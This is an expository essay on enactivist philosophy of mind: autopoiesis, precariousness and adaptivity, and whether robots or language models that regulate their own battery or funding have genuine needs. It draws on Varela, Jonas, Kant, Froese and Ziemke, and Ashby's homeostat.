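# Self-maintenance and precariousness in artificial systems: whether a machine can have needs of its own

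## Self-production, precariousness and the continuity of life and mind

A living thing must take in matter and energy and replace its parts as they wear out, and it dies when it can no longer do so. Enactivism, an approach in cognitive science and the philosophy of mind that dates from the early 1990s, bases its account of the mind on this fact. Enactivists hold that things can be good or bad for an organism because it must continually produce itself and could fail. They argue that an ordinary machine has nothing comparable at stake, since it goes on existing whether or not it runs. But engineers have built robots that manage their own battery charge and software agents that must earn money to pay for their own computing. Philosophers disagree about whether such a system needs its charge or its money in the way an animal needs food.

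### The self-producing cell

The oldest term in the debate is autopoiesis, from the Greek for self-producing. The Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela coined it in the early 1970s for what they took all living things to have in common. They were not after a list of properties, such as growth and movement, or of materials, such as protein. They wanted to describe a form of organization, one that could in principle turn up in other materials too. Varela (1997), in *Patterns of Life*, gave the definition that many later writers use. An autopoietic system is a network of processes that produce components, and these components

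1. keep renewing the very network of processes that made them, and
2. make the system a unit that stands out from the rest of its domain, which for a cell is the domain of molecules.

The standard example is a single cell. Its metabolism is a network of chemical reactions that makes the molecules the cell is built from, including the catalysts that keep the reactions going and the molecules that form the membrane. The membrane in turn keeps this network from dispersing. Di Paolo and Thompson (2014) point out in *The Enactive Approach* that without the membrane, the catalysts would drift apart and the reactions would run at a very different rate or not at all. The membrane also decays, and it lasts only because the metabolism supplies the parts to repair it.

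The matter in the cell changes constantly while the organization stays the same. The definition does not include reproduction, which Varela regarded as a later complication because a unit must exist before it can copy itself.

In 1974, Varela, Maturana and Ricardo Uribe used a computer simulation to try to find out how little chemistry self-production requires. Two kinds of element, a substrate and a few catalysts, moved at random on a two-dimensional grid. Substrate could turn into building blocks, which could link into chains, and the links decayed after a while. Occasionally a chain closed into a loop. Substrate passed through the chain easily, building blocks hardly at all and catalysts never, so a loop that formed around a catalyst kept the catalyst and nearly all the building blocks inside. When a piece of the loop decayed, new building blocks could close the gap. Varela called the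 simulation an explicit attempt at a minimal autopoietic system, though he also wrote that simulations can help a theory of life without reconstituting life.

### Closure and precariousness

By the late 1970s other writers were applying the word autopoiesis to social institutions, which do not synthesize their members as a cell synthesizes its membrane. Varela complained that these writers were confusing autopoiesis with autonomy (Froese and Ziemke, 2009, *Enactive artificial intelligence*). But he thought that nervous and immune systems share some of the cell's circularity, and in 1979 he defined a broader property, organizational closure, to cover them. A system has organizational closure when its processes form a network, depend on one another for their existence, and make up a recognizable unit in whatever domain they belong to. This definition does not require a system to produce its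 own components, so it is not limited to chemical systems.

Froese and Ziemke call a system's autonomy "constitutive" when the system generates its own identity in this way. The qualifier distinguishes it from the everyday engineering sense, in which a robot is autonomous if it works without supervision. They also observe that a definition that names no particular domain is better suited to the sciences of the artificial. A machine builder could hope to satisfy it without first making a metabolism.

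Di Paolo and Thompson, who prefer the term operational closure, describe a way to test for it. An investigator interferes with one process at a time and observes the effect on the others. Turning the dial of a thermostat makes the room warmer or cooler, so the dial only modifies the regulation of temperature. Unplugging the air conditioner ends the regulation, so the air conditioner *enables* it. The investigator draws an arrow for every enabling relation. A group of processes is closed if each member receives an arrow from another member and sends one to another member. A closed group can still depend on processes outside it. A plant needs sunlight, for example, but the sun is not part of the group because it does not need the plant. Closure also does not depend on the investigator's opinion. The loop in a cell exists even if an investigator misses it by never looking at the membrane.

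Closure alone is easy to achieve. Di Paolo and Thompson mention cellular automata, grids of simple units on a computer in which each unit's state depends on its neighbours. Once such a grid has settled down, each unit keeps its state because the others keep theirs, so the dependencies form a closed network even though little is happening. They therefore add a condition, precariousness. A process in a closed network is precarious if it would stop or run down without the network's support.

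In a closed network every process depends on others, and precariousness adds the condition that none has a backup. Suppose a cell's metabolism supplied its membrane with repair material, but the surrounding liquid would supply enough if the metabolism stopped. The membrane would belong to the network but would not be precarious. By a precarious system, Di Paolo and Thompson mean one in which every part tends to stop but is kept going by the rest, so that the whole constantly delays its own breakdown. They set aside the truism that every material thing eventually decays. Enactivists call a system autonomous when it is both closed and precarious.

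### A cell and a thermostat

A thermostat has a goal in a loose sense, which is to keep a room near a set temperature. Temperature is its maintenance variable, a quantity that engineers build a system to keep within bounds. Battery charge in a robot is another example. An observer can say that the thermostat succeeds or fails, but the goal belongs to the person who set the dial. Philosophers call such a purpose extrinsic, because a designer or observer assigns it. An intrinsic purpose would arise from the organization of the system itself. Enactivists think that a cell, which stops existing if its regulation fails for long enough, has an intrinsic purpose.

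Immanuel Kant drew much the same line in the eighteenth century. He called a thing a natural purpose if its parts exist for the sake of one another and also produce one another. The gears of a watch serve one another, but no gear makes another gear. Hans Jonas, a twentieth-century philosopher, restated the contrast for the age of feedback devices such as the target-seeking torpedo. A feedback device still exists when it is switched off, but for an organism "to be going is its very existence", as Jonas wrote in a passage that Froese and Ziemke quote. They apply the point to robots, since a robot that runs out of power remains the same system.

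A cell also sets its own boundary by making a membrane, whereas a mobile robot's boundary is chosen by the researcher who studies it. Stapleton and Froese (2016), in *The Enactive Philosophy of Embodiment*, note that a researcher may count the robot, the swarm it belongs to, or the robot together with its surroundings as the system, depending on what the researcher wants to explain.

The contrast is less clear than the two examples suggest, however. Imagine a thermostat in a polar hut, with circuits that fail in hard frost. The thermostat keeps the heating working, and the heating keeps the thermostat working. Since each process stops without the other, the pair looks closed and precarious by the letter of the test. Enactivists would presumably still deny that it needs warmth, for a reason Jonas supplies. The frozen thermostat is still a thermostat, and a mild day may start it up again. But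 that answer requires more than activities that depend on one another. The thing's existence, and not just its operation, must depend on what it does.

### How purpose entered the theory

Maturana and Varela described living things as a class of machines, and did not at first connect autopoiesis with purpose. The English edition of their work, *Autopoiesis and Cognition* (1980), has a chapter called "Dispensability of Teleonomy" (teleonomy is biologists' word for the apparent purposiveness of organisms). The chapter's first section is titled "Purposelessness".

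The enactive approach got its name in 1991 from *The Embodied Mind*, which Varela wrote with the philosopher Evan Thompson and the psychologist Eleanor Rosch. The book drew on phenomenology, the philosophical study of experience as people live it, and on Buddhist psychology, and it left out most of the earlier biology. *The Embodied Mind* even described Rodney Brooks's robots, which reacted to their surroundings without a central plan, as an example of a fully enactive artificial intelligence. Froese and Ziemke remark that many researchers would no longer describe them that way, because the robots have no constitutive autonomy.

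In 1997, Varela wrote that a cell responds to each breakdown by acting on what is missing, so that its identity might continue, but he immediately added that "so that" implied no teleology. Five years later, he had dropped this reservation. In *Life after Kant*, Weber and Varela (2002) complained that it had become customary since Kant to treat purposiveness in organisms as something the observer adds. They proposed instead that purpose is a real biological feature, and tied it to the process by which a living thing establishes its own identity.

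Di Paolo (2005), in *Autopoiesis, adaptivity, teleology, agency*, accepted the aim but argued that autopoiesis was not enough to achieve it. He argued that a system also needs adaptivity, the capacity to detect that it is drifting toward the edge of its viability set (the range of states within which it continues to exist) and to turn back. The fullest statement is Thompson's *Mind in Life* (2007), which he and Varela began planning in 1994 as a sequel to *The Embodied Mind*. Thompson finished the book alone after Varela died in 2001.

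The definition of autopoiesis changed little throughout, but enactivists came to draw a different conclusion from it. That change, between 1997 and 2002, seems to owe more to a rereading of Kant and Jonas than to any discovery about cells. A reader can therefore accept the whole account of the cell without crediting cells with purposes, and some do. Rodriguez-Vergara, Rostowski and Husbands (2025), in *Strange (mental) machines*, describe one group of theorists who have returned to Maturana's purposeless mechanisms, and another, the radical enactivists, who keep biological norms but deny that simple organisms make or grasp meanings. Rodriguez-Vergara and colleagues think that the continuity of life and mind has recently lost support in cognitive science, and that researchers in artificial life mostly don't discuss it.

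### How closely life and mind belong together

Claims of life-mind continuity vary greatly in strength. The most modest is that life and mind share organizing principles. Following Peter Godfrey-Smith, Thompson (2004) formulates this in *Life and mind* as the claim that the organizational properties characteristic of mind are an enriched version of those fundamental to life. This claim does not exclude a mind that is not alive, so a machine that acquired the right organization in some other way would be a candidate.

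A stronger claim is that life is *sufficient* for mind, so that every living thing, including bacteria, is cognitive to some degree. Many people find this the hardest part of enactivism to accept. It hardly matters for the question of machines, though, because even if all living things have minds, it does not follow that only living things do.

If life is *necessary* for mind, present machines have no minds, but enactivists have not always been clear about whether they think it is. Maturana wrote in 1970 that "living as a process is a process of cognition", and the theory's slogan became "living is cognition". Thompson notes that readers have taken the "is" in two ways. Some, such as John Stewart, read it as an identity, which makes life both necessary and sufficient for cognition. Others take it to mean only that all living things are cognitive, which makes life sufficient and allows that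 nonliving things could be cognitive too.

*Mind in Life* begins with a statement that has elements of every version. Thompson writes that mind is present wherever life is, and that mind "in its most articulated forms belongs to life". The first claim makes life sufficient for mind. The second comes close to making life necessary, but only for the most developed minds.

Stapleton and Froese reported in 2016 that enactivists still disagreed about what cognition requires. Some held that life is necessary but not sufficient, while others held that autonomy is necessary, whether or not it takes the form of autopoiesis. Stapleton and Froese maintain that any genuine agent has a biological body, but they allow that an artificial system could count as an individual if its own processes held it together and set it apart from its environment.

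### Thompson's five steps

Thompson's 2004 lecture connects life to mind through five linked propositions, which makes it easier to see which ones a machine might fail to satisfy.

1. Life is autopoiesis. A boundary, with a molecular reaction network inside it that produces and regenerates both itself and the boundary, is necessary and sufficient for minimal life.
2. Autopoiesis gives rise to a self. Because the system is closed in the sense described above, there is an individual, a living body.
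3. A self brings a world with it. The individual has its own domain of interactions, which the biologist Jakob von Uexküll called an *Umwelt*.
4. To have a self and a world is to engage in sense-making. The organism's world is the environment as the organism makes sense of it, a place where some things attract and others repel.
5. Sense-making is cognition, in the minimal sense of perceiving and acting in ways that keep the organism viable.

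Thompson borrows Varela's example of a bacterium in a sugar solution. The cell tumbles until it happens to face a direction in which the sugar concentration is rising, then swims forward for as long as the concentration keeps rising. A chemist can describe the sugar, the receptors and the rotating flagella without mentioning food, because sucrose is food only in relation to a cell whose metabolism can use it. Enactivists use the term sense-making for treating encounters as good or bad for one's own continued existence, and they consider it the basic form of cognition.

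Margaret Boden, a philosopher of artificial intelligence, objected that this confuses cognition with adaptation and that the word "cognition" should be used more strictly. Thompson answered that, in the autopoietic tradition, an organism is adapted as long as it has not disintegrated, while cognition is the activity that keeps it from disintegrating. This distinguishes the two but does not establish that "cognition" is the right name for the second, so a reader who agrees with Boden can reject the fifth step and still accept the other four. The dispute matters little to the question of needs. The argument also does not depend on consciousness, since Thompson does not take sense-making to imply that a bacterium feels anything.

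The first step has needed revision. Chemists have made small vesicles that produce and repair their own membranes but have no metabolism inside. In *Living Ways of Sense Making*, Thompson (2011) concedes that these are autopoietic in a minimal sense but not recognizably alive. They cannot adjust to their surroundings as a bacterium does, and he now requires adaptivity as well. Self-production is therefore no longer enough, but engineers already know a good deal about monitoring and regulation, which are part of what is missing.

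The second step matters most for machines. A robot's builder can accept the first, since it concerns life and the builder might not claim to have made anything alive. The third and fourth steps concern a world and value *for* someone, so they do not apply until that someone exists. Whether a machine has needs therefore depends on whether anything in its organization makes it an individual in its own right, as the closed network of reactions does for the cell.

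Thompson and Stapleton (2009), in *Making Sense of Sense-Making*, say that organization need not be chemical. They write that nothing in principle rules out ways of being autonomous other than autopoiesis, and that autonomy is what provides the bridge to cognition. This leaves the possibility open for machines but sets a demanding standard. On Froese and Ziemke's account, current robots have an identity that their designers imposed by arranging matter in a certain way. Froese and Ziemke also admit that the link between precarious existence and a meaningful perspective is not logically necessary, and they ask readers to judge it by the coherence of the resulting theory.

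Suppose an engineer gives a robot an internal quantity that falls as the robot works, and programs it to look for a charger when the quantity gets low. For Stapleton and Froese, such a robot moves *as if* it were satisfying needs, whereas a living system actually has needs, because a system with no needs left to satisfy is no longer alive. A robot with a flat battery stays intact until somebody plugs it in. A language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text to produce more of it, may stop running when the money for its computing runs out, but a copy normally remains on disk. If an engineer gives a robot or a language model something like hunger, does it then need anything?

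## The case that only a precarious, self-producing system has norms of its own

Enactivists answer that it does not. An engineer who gives a robot something like hunger has, in their view, added a signal without making anyone who could be hungry. Their argument concerns norms, which are standards by which things can go well or badly. A norm is a system's own if it holds because of what the system is and does. It is somebody else's if it holds only because a person wants a certain result. In its strongest form the argument has four premises:

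1. A norm can belong to a system only if the system is an individual in its own right, something *for which* things can go well or badly.
2. A system is such an individual only if its own activity produces it and keeps it in existence.
3. That activity can fail, so events are good or bad for the individual according to whether they help or hinder it.
4. To treat some events as better or worse than others, the individual must also detect where it is heading and act on what it detects.

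If this is right, a robot that would still exist if it stopped running has no norms of its own, however well it manages its battery. Few people deny that a system must detect trouble to avoid it. The dispute is mostly about whether being an individual requires self-production, and whether the risk of perishing is enough to make anything good or bad.

### Kant's tree

In the *Critique of Judgement* (1790), Kant wrote that a thing exists as a natural purpose if it is "both cause and effect of itself". His example was a tree, which produces other trees, so the species is cause and effect of itself. A tree also produces itself as an individual, by turning the matter it absorbs into its own substance. Its parts also preserve one another, as the leaves feed the branches that carry them.

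Kant distinguished this from usefulness. Rivers are useful for navigation, but he refused to explain them as existing for the sake of ships. A tree's purposes lie inside it. Because its parts produce one another, every relation of cause and effect in the tree is also a relation of means and end. The leaves and branches are means to each other, whether or not the tree is useful to anyone.

Kant stopped short of claiming that trees really have purposes. He thought that humans can never understand an organism through mechanical causes alone and must judge it as though it had purposes, but that they cannot find out whether it does. Weber and Varela call this an unstable middle position. They think Kant's account of self-organization anticipated the definition of autopoiesis almost word for word. To get past his "as though", they draw on two later sources, the science of self-organizing systems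 and Jonas's philosophy of the living body.

### Jonas and the torpedo

Jonas developed his view partly in opposition to cybernetics, the science of control and feedback that grew up in the 1940s. Its founders Arturo Rosenblueth, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow had explained purposeful behaviour as negative feedback, in which a device registers how far it is from a target and corrects its course, as a target-seeking torpedo does. Jonas asked whether the torpedo is a whole with an identity of its own that could have the purpose. He found only a sensing device connected to a moving device. He argued that an action is purposive only if there is a centre of concern between the sensing and the moving.

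Jonas traced concern to metabolism. A torpedo remains the same torpedo by keeping the same parts in the same arrangement, but an organism remains the same organism only by continually replacing its matter. If this exchange stopped, the organism would be only the matter it contained at that moment, and it would be dead. He called this relation needful freedom. The living form is free of any particular portion of matter, since it outlasts each one, but it needs an unbroken supply.

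Froese and Ziemke write that a robot exists in the mode of "being by being" and an organism in the mode of "being by doing". A robot can destroy itself by driving off a roof, but it does not have to do anything to go on existing.

The argument requires both self-production and precariousness. A sandcastle is precarious, but no activity of its own holds it together, so the tide is not bad *for the sandcastle*. A self-producing system that could never fail would have nothing to gain or lose from what happened to it. An organism meets both conditions, because it maintains itself through its own activity and will die if that activity stops. For Jonas, this is how value first entered the universe.

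Jonas also appealed to experience. People know from the inside what it is to want to go on living, and he thought this gives them evidence of purpose that no physical description contains. In his view, a living observer who watches a bacterium swim away from a harmful chemical can recognize the same striving in it. He wrote that "life can only be known by life". Jonas therefore traced the idea of natural purpose to the observer's own body, whereas Kant had traced it to the limits of the observer's understanding.

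This evidence is strong for a person, reasonable for a dog, and weak for a bacterium, which has no nervous system. Critics regard extending it to bacteria as anthropomorphism. A defender of the argument can do without this evidence, but "concern" then means only that a system's existence depends on how its own activity turns out, and the defender has to show that this dependence alone is enough to create a norm.

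### From self-production to purpose

Jonas lacked a biological theory of how matter could organize itself into a living individual. Weber and Varela think autopoiesis supplies one. They grant that a biochemist can describe the loop between metabolism and membrane entirely from the outside, and that most do. But they think the loop also establishes a point of view, because the cell itself draws the boundary between it and everything else. They conclude that self-production is "already and inevitably a self-affirmation", because everything the cell does to produce itself also serves to keep it the individual it is.

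They describe two forms of purpose that follow from this. The basic purpose of a living thing is to maintain its own identity. The second, which arises from the first, is to give meaning to its surroundings. This is the sense-making of Thompson's fourth step. Only a small part of the physical environment enters an organism's world. A radio wave that leaves a bacterium's chemistry unchanged, for example, is not part of the bacterium's world.

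Proponents of this view deny that it reduces an organism's norms to survival for its own sake. Jonas remarked that if permanence were all that mattered, life should never have started. A rock lasts longer than any animal. An organism maintains a particular way of existing, which sets the standard by which things go well or badly for it.

Weber and Varela conclude that only a self-producing individual supports a strong notion of intrinsic purpose, and that anyone who accepts that such precarious individuals exist must also accept that they have intrinsic purpose. The second claim is bolder, and it rules out Maturana's earlier position that living things produce themselves but have no purposes.

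The argument depends heavily on the word "self-affirmation". A loop of processes persists as long as the processes continue, but calling this affirmation adds the claim that the processes are *for* persisting. A more sober version of the argument compares a thermostat with a cell membrane. To judge whether a thermostat works, one has to know what its owner wanted, since the same circuit could be used to warm a room or to spoil a laboratory sample by holding it at a fixed temperature. A membrane can be judged by looking only at the cell, because a membrane that leaks too much destroys the cell it belongs to. The standard therefore comes from the system itself. Critics reply that a condition for continuing to exist is not yet a norm, but this version at least does not depend on attributing human striving to a cell.

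The claim also needs adjusting to cover animals. Weber and Varela apply autopoiesis in the strict sense to single cells. They hold that a many-celled organism does not construct itself by the same principles and that its autonomy comes from the organization of its nervous system. If norms required strict autopoiesis, a dog's cells would have norms but the dog as a whole would not. The later argument therefore uses the broader notion of constitutive autonomy, which covers the dog and does not exclude machines in advance.

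### Better and worse

Di Paolo saw a gap in this reasoning. A system either has autopoietic organization or lacks it, so the only norm autopoiesis can supply is all-or-nothing. Every event the system survives is equally acceptable, and an event that destroys the system leaves nobody for whom it could have been bad. By this norm, a starving bacterium is doing as well as a well-fed one. The definition of autopoiesis also doesn't require a system to compensate for damage or improve its situation, so a cell that survived only because it was sturdy and lucky could still satisfy it.

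Adaptivity is meant to fill the gap. In Di Paolo's definition, which Froese and Ziemke quote, an adaptive system can, at least in some circumstances, regulate its own states and its relation to the environment. When it comes close enough to the edge of its viability set, it distinguishes tendencies that lead toward the edge from those that lead away. It then weakens or reverses the dangerous tendencies, so that it does not reach the edge while still moving outward.

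Some simple notation makes this more exact. Let *x* be the state of the system and *V* its viability set. Bare autopoiesis distinguishes two cases only, *x* inside *V* and *x* outside it. Now let *D* be the distance from *x* to the nearest edge of *V*, and let *v* be the rate at which *D* changes. If *v* is negative the system is drifting toward the edge, and if *v* is positive it is moving away. An adaptive system meets two conditions when *D* is small:

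- it responds differently to *v* < 0 and *v* > 0, and
- when *v* < 0, its response raises *v* toward zero or above it before *D* reaches zero.

Suppose a bacterium's survival depends only on its energy reserve, *E*, and it dies when *E* falls to 20 units. Then *V* consists of all values of *E* above 20, and *D* = *E* − 20. The cell uses 3 units a minute. These numbers are only illustrative.

| Minute | Where the cell is | Uptake per minute | *D* | *v* | Time left at this rate |
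|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Thin sugar | 1 | 30 | −2 | 15 minutes |
| 5 | Part of the way up the gradient | 2 | 20 | −1 | 20 minutes |
| 10 | Rich sugar | 5 | 15 | +2 | No limit |

At minute 5 the cell is still heading for the edge, but more slowly than before. By minute 10 it has turned round. The reserve stayed above 20 throughout, so under bare autopoiesis all these moments are equally good. The thin patch is worse than the rich one only once adaptivity is added, because the cell itself then distinguishes the two and acts on the difference.

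If a current carried a passive cell up the same gradient, the numbers could be identical, but the cell would not be adaptive. Di Paolo distinguishes being coupled to an environment, as every physical thing is, from regulating that coupling, and he calls only the regulation "behaviour".

Di Paolo's definition seems to require a cell to know where the limit of its survival lies, which would take an outside view that no cell has. Froese and Ziemke answer that the cell need only monitor its own effort, since a worsening situation changes the resources it must use to compensate. This complicates the standard example of a bacterium swimming toward sugar. A receptor on its surface registers the sugar, but if the cell swam the same way whether starving or full, it would benefit from swimming without registering how close it was to death. It would then fit the definition only loosely, because a clear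 case needs some connection between the cell's swimming and its condition.

Xabier Barandiaran and Alvaro Moreno, whom Froese and Ziemke follow here, add that a regulatory mechanism must be partly separate from the metabolism it regulates. A mechanism cannot detect and correct a process from which it is indistinguishable. The bacterium *E. coli* has such a mechanism, with dedicated sensors and effectors. But engineers know how to build mechanisms of this kind, and they could give a robot one without making the robot self-producing.

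### Two requirements

The same notation can describe a robot. If *E* is the robot's battery charge and 20 is a percentage, *D* and *v* keep their meanings, and a robot that heads for its charger when *v* is negative and *D* is small meets both conditions. But the mathematics does not determine whether the limit of 20 is the robot's own or someone else's.

Froese and Ziemke state two systemic requirements. The first is constitutive autonomy, which is necessary for intrinsic purpose but by itself gives only the uniform norm of staying in existence. The second is adaptivity, which is necessary for sense-making and gives the graded norms of better and worse. They argue that sense-making needs both, so adaptivity without constitutive autonomy has no meaning for the system that exhibits it.

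One argument for this view is that a limit imposed from outside is arbitrary. An experimenter who counts a robot as successful while it stays on a table could just as well require it to stay on the left half, and the robot would be no better or worse off. An engineer can likewise move the threshold for recharging from 20 per cent to 40. Nobody can choose the level of food at which a bacterium starves, because that depends on when the reactions that make the bacterium can no longer continue.

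Froese and Ziemke do not count the point at which a robot with an empty battery stops as an intrinsic limit, even though no one chooses it, because it limits what the robot does and not whether it exists. Their argument here depends on Jonas's distinction, without which the point at which the robot runs out of energy would be no more arbitrary than the point at which a cell does.

Another reason concerns agency. When a robot pushes a box, the relation between the two changes, and in physical terms the change belongs equally to both. Calling the robot the agent means treating it as the centre of the interaction. On this account, a cell is the centre of its interactions with its surroundings because they would not occur if the cell did not continually produce itself, whereas a robot is the centre only because an observer chooses to treat it that way.

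### A robot with hunger and thirst

By the time Froese and Ziemke wrote, many roboticists had dropped the idea that intelligence is the manipulation of symbols. They worked in embodied AI, building robots whose behaviour arose from constant interaction with their surroundings. One of the field's design principles, which Rolf Pfeifer and his colleagues had codified, was to equip a robot with a value system, a built-in mechanism that gives the robot feedback on its actions and is supposed to motivate it.

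Froese and Ziemke consider this the most questionable principle on Pfeifer's list. Their example is a robot built by the cognitive scientist Domenico Parisi, whose controller received two additional inputs, one encoding hunger and the other thirst. The inputs affected what the robot did, but they write that explaining its behaviour by a desire to drink and so avoid thirst is metaphorical at best and misleading at worst. The robot would have done exactly the same things if Parisi had called the inputs A and B.

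Froese and Ziemke adapt an older criticism of symbolic AI. Hubert Dreyfus, drawing on the philosopher Martin Heidegger, had argued that a program's facts and rules mean nothing to it by themselves, and that programmers cannot solve this by adding facts about which facts are relevant, since those would be more facts of the same kind. Froese and Ziemke apply this reasoning to signals. A robot's controller turns sensor readings into motor commands. A value signal makes the conversion more complicated and the robot's behaviour more flexible, but they see no point at which the added complexity would make the robot care about its charge.

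Taken alone, this argument would also imply that an animal's hunger does not matter to the animal. A hormone that makes an animal eat also only changes the relation between what the animal senses and what it does, and a physiologist could describe it as one more input. Froese and Ziemke would presumably reply that the hormone matters because the metabolism behind it really will fail if the animal does not eat. But then the criticism of value systems applies to Parisi's robot only if one already accepts that a system must produce itself to have anything at stake, so it is not an independent argument for that claim.

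### The hard problem of enactive AI

The two requirements lead Froese and Ziemke to two principles for building an enactive machine. The system must be able to generate its own identity at some level of description, and it must actively regulate its interaction with the environment in relation to a viability constraint. The phrase "at some level of description" allows for a system that does not look autonomous from one perspective but is autonomous from another.

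On a weak reading of the principle about regulation, a designer may impose the constraint, and engineers can satisfy the principle with existing methods. The strong reading requires the constraint to come from an identity the system generates itself, so a system can satisfy this principle only if it also satisfies the other one.

Froese and Ziemke call self-generated identity the hard problem of enactive AI. It is a problem of construction, unlike the "hard problem" of consciousness that its name recalls. A designer who assembles a robot thereby decides what the robot is, so Froese and Ziemke propose that engineers instead design the conditions in which an agent could form itself. Roboticists in the embodied tradition build an agent and hope that the right behaviour emerges when it meets its environment. An enactive engineer would have to prepare an environment from which the agent itself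 emerges, and hope that it then behaves in the right way. Froese and Ziemke call this "engineering second-order emergence".

It rules out the two most popular ways of making autonomous robots. Explicit design fails for the reason just given. Artificial evolution, in which a program generates many candidate controllers, scores them and breeds from the best, also fails. No engineer writes the winning controller, but the designer still has to specify, at least roughly, what counts as an individual before the program can start scoring. Froese and Ziemke want the designer to have no direct influence on the agent at all.

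This last demand is stricter than their own definitions support. They praise the concept of autopoiesis because it identifies a living system by its present organization, not by its behavior or origin. If a chemist assembled a working bacterium molecule by molecule, and it then maintained itself as other bacteria do, it would satisfy the definition. The definition does exclude a system whose identity *continues* to depend on an arrangement that someone else made.

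Froese and Ziemke also see a practical benefit. A homeostatic system, one that corrects departures from a set range, protects the quantities it regulates but not the mechanism that regulates them. A thermostat, for example, can correct the temperature of a room but can't repair itself. An autopoietic system keeps its own organization constant, so it also protects the regulating mechanism. They call this holistic robustness, and an engineer could want it without caring whether the machine has purposes.

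### Type I and Type II systems

Froese and Ziemke sort artificial systems by their mode of existence into Type I systems, which exist by being, and Type II systems, which exist by doing. Each type has three subclasses based on how the system interacts with its environment.

| How the system interacts | Type I: exists whether or not it acts | Type II: exists only by acting |
|---|---|---|
| a. Minimally | Expert systems that turn a user's input into advice | A model cell that repairs its membrane |
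| b. Through sensing and moving, or their equivalent | Brooks's robots | A model cell that moves toward its food |
| c. By regulating its own sensing and moving | Simulated robots that adapt to altered senses | None by 2009 |

Di Paolo built one of the best examples of Type Ic. He used artificial evolution to produce a simulated robot that approached lights and kept the firing rate of each of its artificial neurons within a set range. Whenever a neuron left the range, a rule changed the strength of its incoming connections. Di Paolo then swapped the robot's left and right light sensors. At first the robot avoided the lights, which drove its neurons out of range. The connections then changed until the firing rates settled, and in some cases the robot began to approach lights again, although nothing like the swap had occurred during its evolution.

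The robot's adaptation to a disturbance nobody had prepared it for does not show that it had a stake in finding the light. Froese and Ziemke point out that the link between stable neurons and successful behaviour is largely arbitrary, since evolution happened to tie them together. Another robot could bring its neurons back into range and go on avoiding lights, and nothing would be wrong by its internal standard. A bacterium cannot separate the two, because the sugar it reaches keeps its regulating machinery in existence.

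Their example of Type IIa is a mathematical model by Paul Bourgine and John Stewart, with four kinds of component. Molecules of A drift in through a spherical membrane, and pairs of them combine on its inner surface to form B. The membrane consists of C, which slowly decays into D and drifts away, leaving holes. When a B meets a hole, it attaches there, turns into C and closes the hole, though a B may escape through a hole that is too large. The cell therefore makes the material that repairs its membrane, and the membrane holds that material in and helps to make it. The model is self-producing but cannot detect or respond to trouble, so it illustrates the gap that Di Paolo identified.

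Takashi Ikegami and Keisuke Suzuki came closer to modelling behaviour with Type IIb. They extended the 1974 grid simulation by letting pieces of the membrane join, leave and shift position. In uniform surroundings, their cell wandered at random. When one side of the grid held more substrate, the cell moved toward it, because the membrane broke and repaired itself more often on the side facing away. Rounder cells moved faster. The cell had no sensor, and no one had programmed it to seek food. Froese and Ziemke call the simulation a minimal model of intrinsic purpose, since the same process produces the cell and moves it.

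A Type IIc system would also regulate such movement. Froese and Ziemke suggest starting with the rate at which pieces leave the membrane in the simulation. This rate affects the cell's shape and so its speed, but the experimenters set it. If the cell's own operations could alter the rate, the cell might speed up when its situation got worse. Froese and Ziemke reported in 2009 that no one had created a system of this class. They also denied that EcoBot-II, a robot powered by living microbes, has a metabolism of its own.

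Froese and Ziemke's two examples of Type II systems are models, which they present as aids to understanding. They do not claim that a simulated cell has purposes, and they report that enactivists disagree about whether a simulation of an autonomous system can itself be autonomous. So, strictly speaking, the right-hand side of the table contains no machine that anyone agreed was an individual in its own right.

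### Necessary conditions

Froese and Ziemke claim that constitutive autonomy and adaptivity are necessary for an agent to have a perspective of its own, but not that they are sufficient. They expect enactivist work on emotion, goals and social life to add further requirements. Building a Type IIc system would therefore remove their main objection without proving that the system was an agent.

They are just as careful about feeling. Their admission that precarious existence does not logically entail a meaningful perspective comes in a footnote about consciousness, where they also write that grounding meaning in metabolism does not really solve the problem of why there is something it is like to be an organism. They think only that precarious existence has the right kind of features to give rise to a point of view. Someone could therefore accept that a cell has norms of its own and still doubt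 that anything matters to it in the way pain matters to a person.

The verdict on robots requires only that norms belong to individuals and that individuals must produce themselves, so it does not depend on whether bacteria feel anything or even have norms. The contrast between a cell and a torpedo supports the requirement of self-production but cannot establish it, because a cell is also far more complex, has an evolutionary history and regulates many quantities at once. Someone who thinks one of these other differences gives a cell its norms can agree that a torpedo has none and still hope that a better machine could have them.

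## The case that regulating internal variables is enough

Some researchers think a system has needs if it senses its own condition and acts to keep that condition within bounds, whatever the system is made of and wherever the bounds come from. On this view, a mouse that keeps warm and a robot that keeps its battery charged both have needs, although the mouse has many more. A target-seeking torpedo has no needs because it registers the ship's position but not its own condition, rather than because it lacks a metabolism.

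Froese, Virgo and Izquierdo group views of this kind with others that see the autonomy of living things and that of most artificial agents as differing at most in degree. The group includes the broadest engineering usage, in which even a remotely controlled Mars rover counts as autonomous. The regulation view is stricter. It excludes a rover whose operators on Earth watch its battery and decide when it should recharge, because that rover does not regulate itself. It also excludes an ordinary thermostat, which regulates the temperature of a room rather than its own condition. The thermostat in the polar hut, whose circuits fail in hard frost, comes close to meeting the standard, and someone who holds the regulation view may have to accept that it needs warmth.

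### Ashby's essential variables

The view owes most to the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby. In *Design for a Brain* (1952), he asked how a nervous system made of ordinary physical parts could come to behave adaptively. He used the term "essential variables" for a few quantities in an animal, such as its body temperature and blood sugar. The animal survives as long as these stay within certain limits, and Ashby counted behaviour as adaptive if it keeps them there.

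He also proposed a mechanism, which he called ultrastability. It has two feedback loops, one nested in the other, and works like this:

1. The animal senses its surroundings and acts on them. Its present internal settings determine how it responds.
2. As long as every essential variable is within its limits, the settings stay as they are.
3. When a variable leaves its limits, the settings change at random.
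4. They go on changing until some combination brings the variable back. That combination then stays, because nothing triggers a further change.

In the late 1940s, Ashby built a machine on this plan called the homeostat. It had four connected units, each with a pivoted magnet whose distance from the centre represented an essential variable. When a magnet moved too far from the centre, a switch stepped to the next of 25 settings, whose values Ashby took from a table of random numbers. The four switches allowed 390,625 combinations. If Ashby reversed a connection so that a unit's corrections increased the deviation, the homeostat stepped through new settings until it was stable again.

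Froese and Ziemke regard this work as early proof that behaviour can look intelligent without an equally intelligent mechanism behind it. They also cite David Kirsh's objection to simple adaptive robots, which is that the same failure can require different repairs in different situations, so detecting a failure is not enough to determine what to do. The homeostat responds to failure by trying another random configuration. That works with four units, but in a large system where every variable has to come right at once, a random search could take longer than the animal's lifetime. Ashby recognised this problem and argued that a large system must adapt in parts that are mostly independent of one another.

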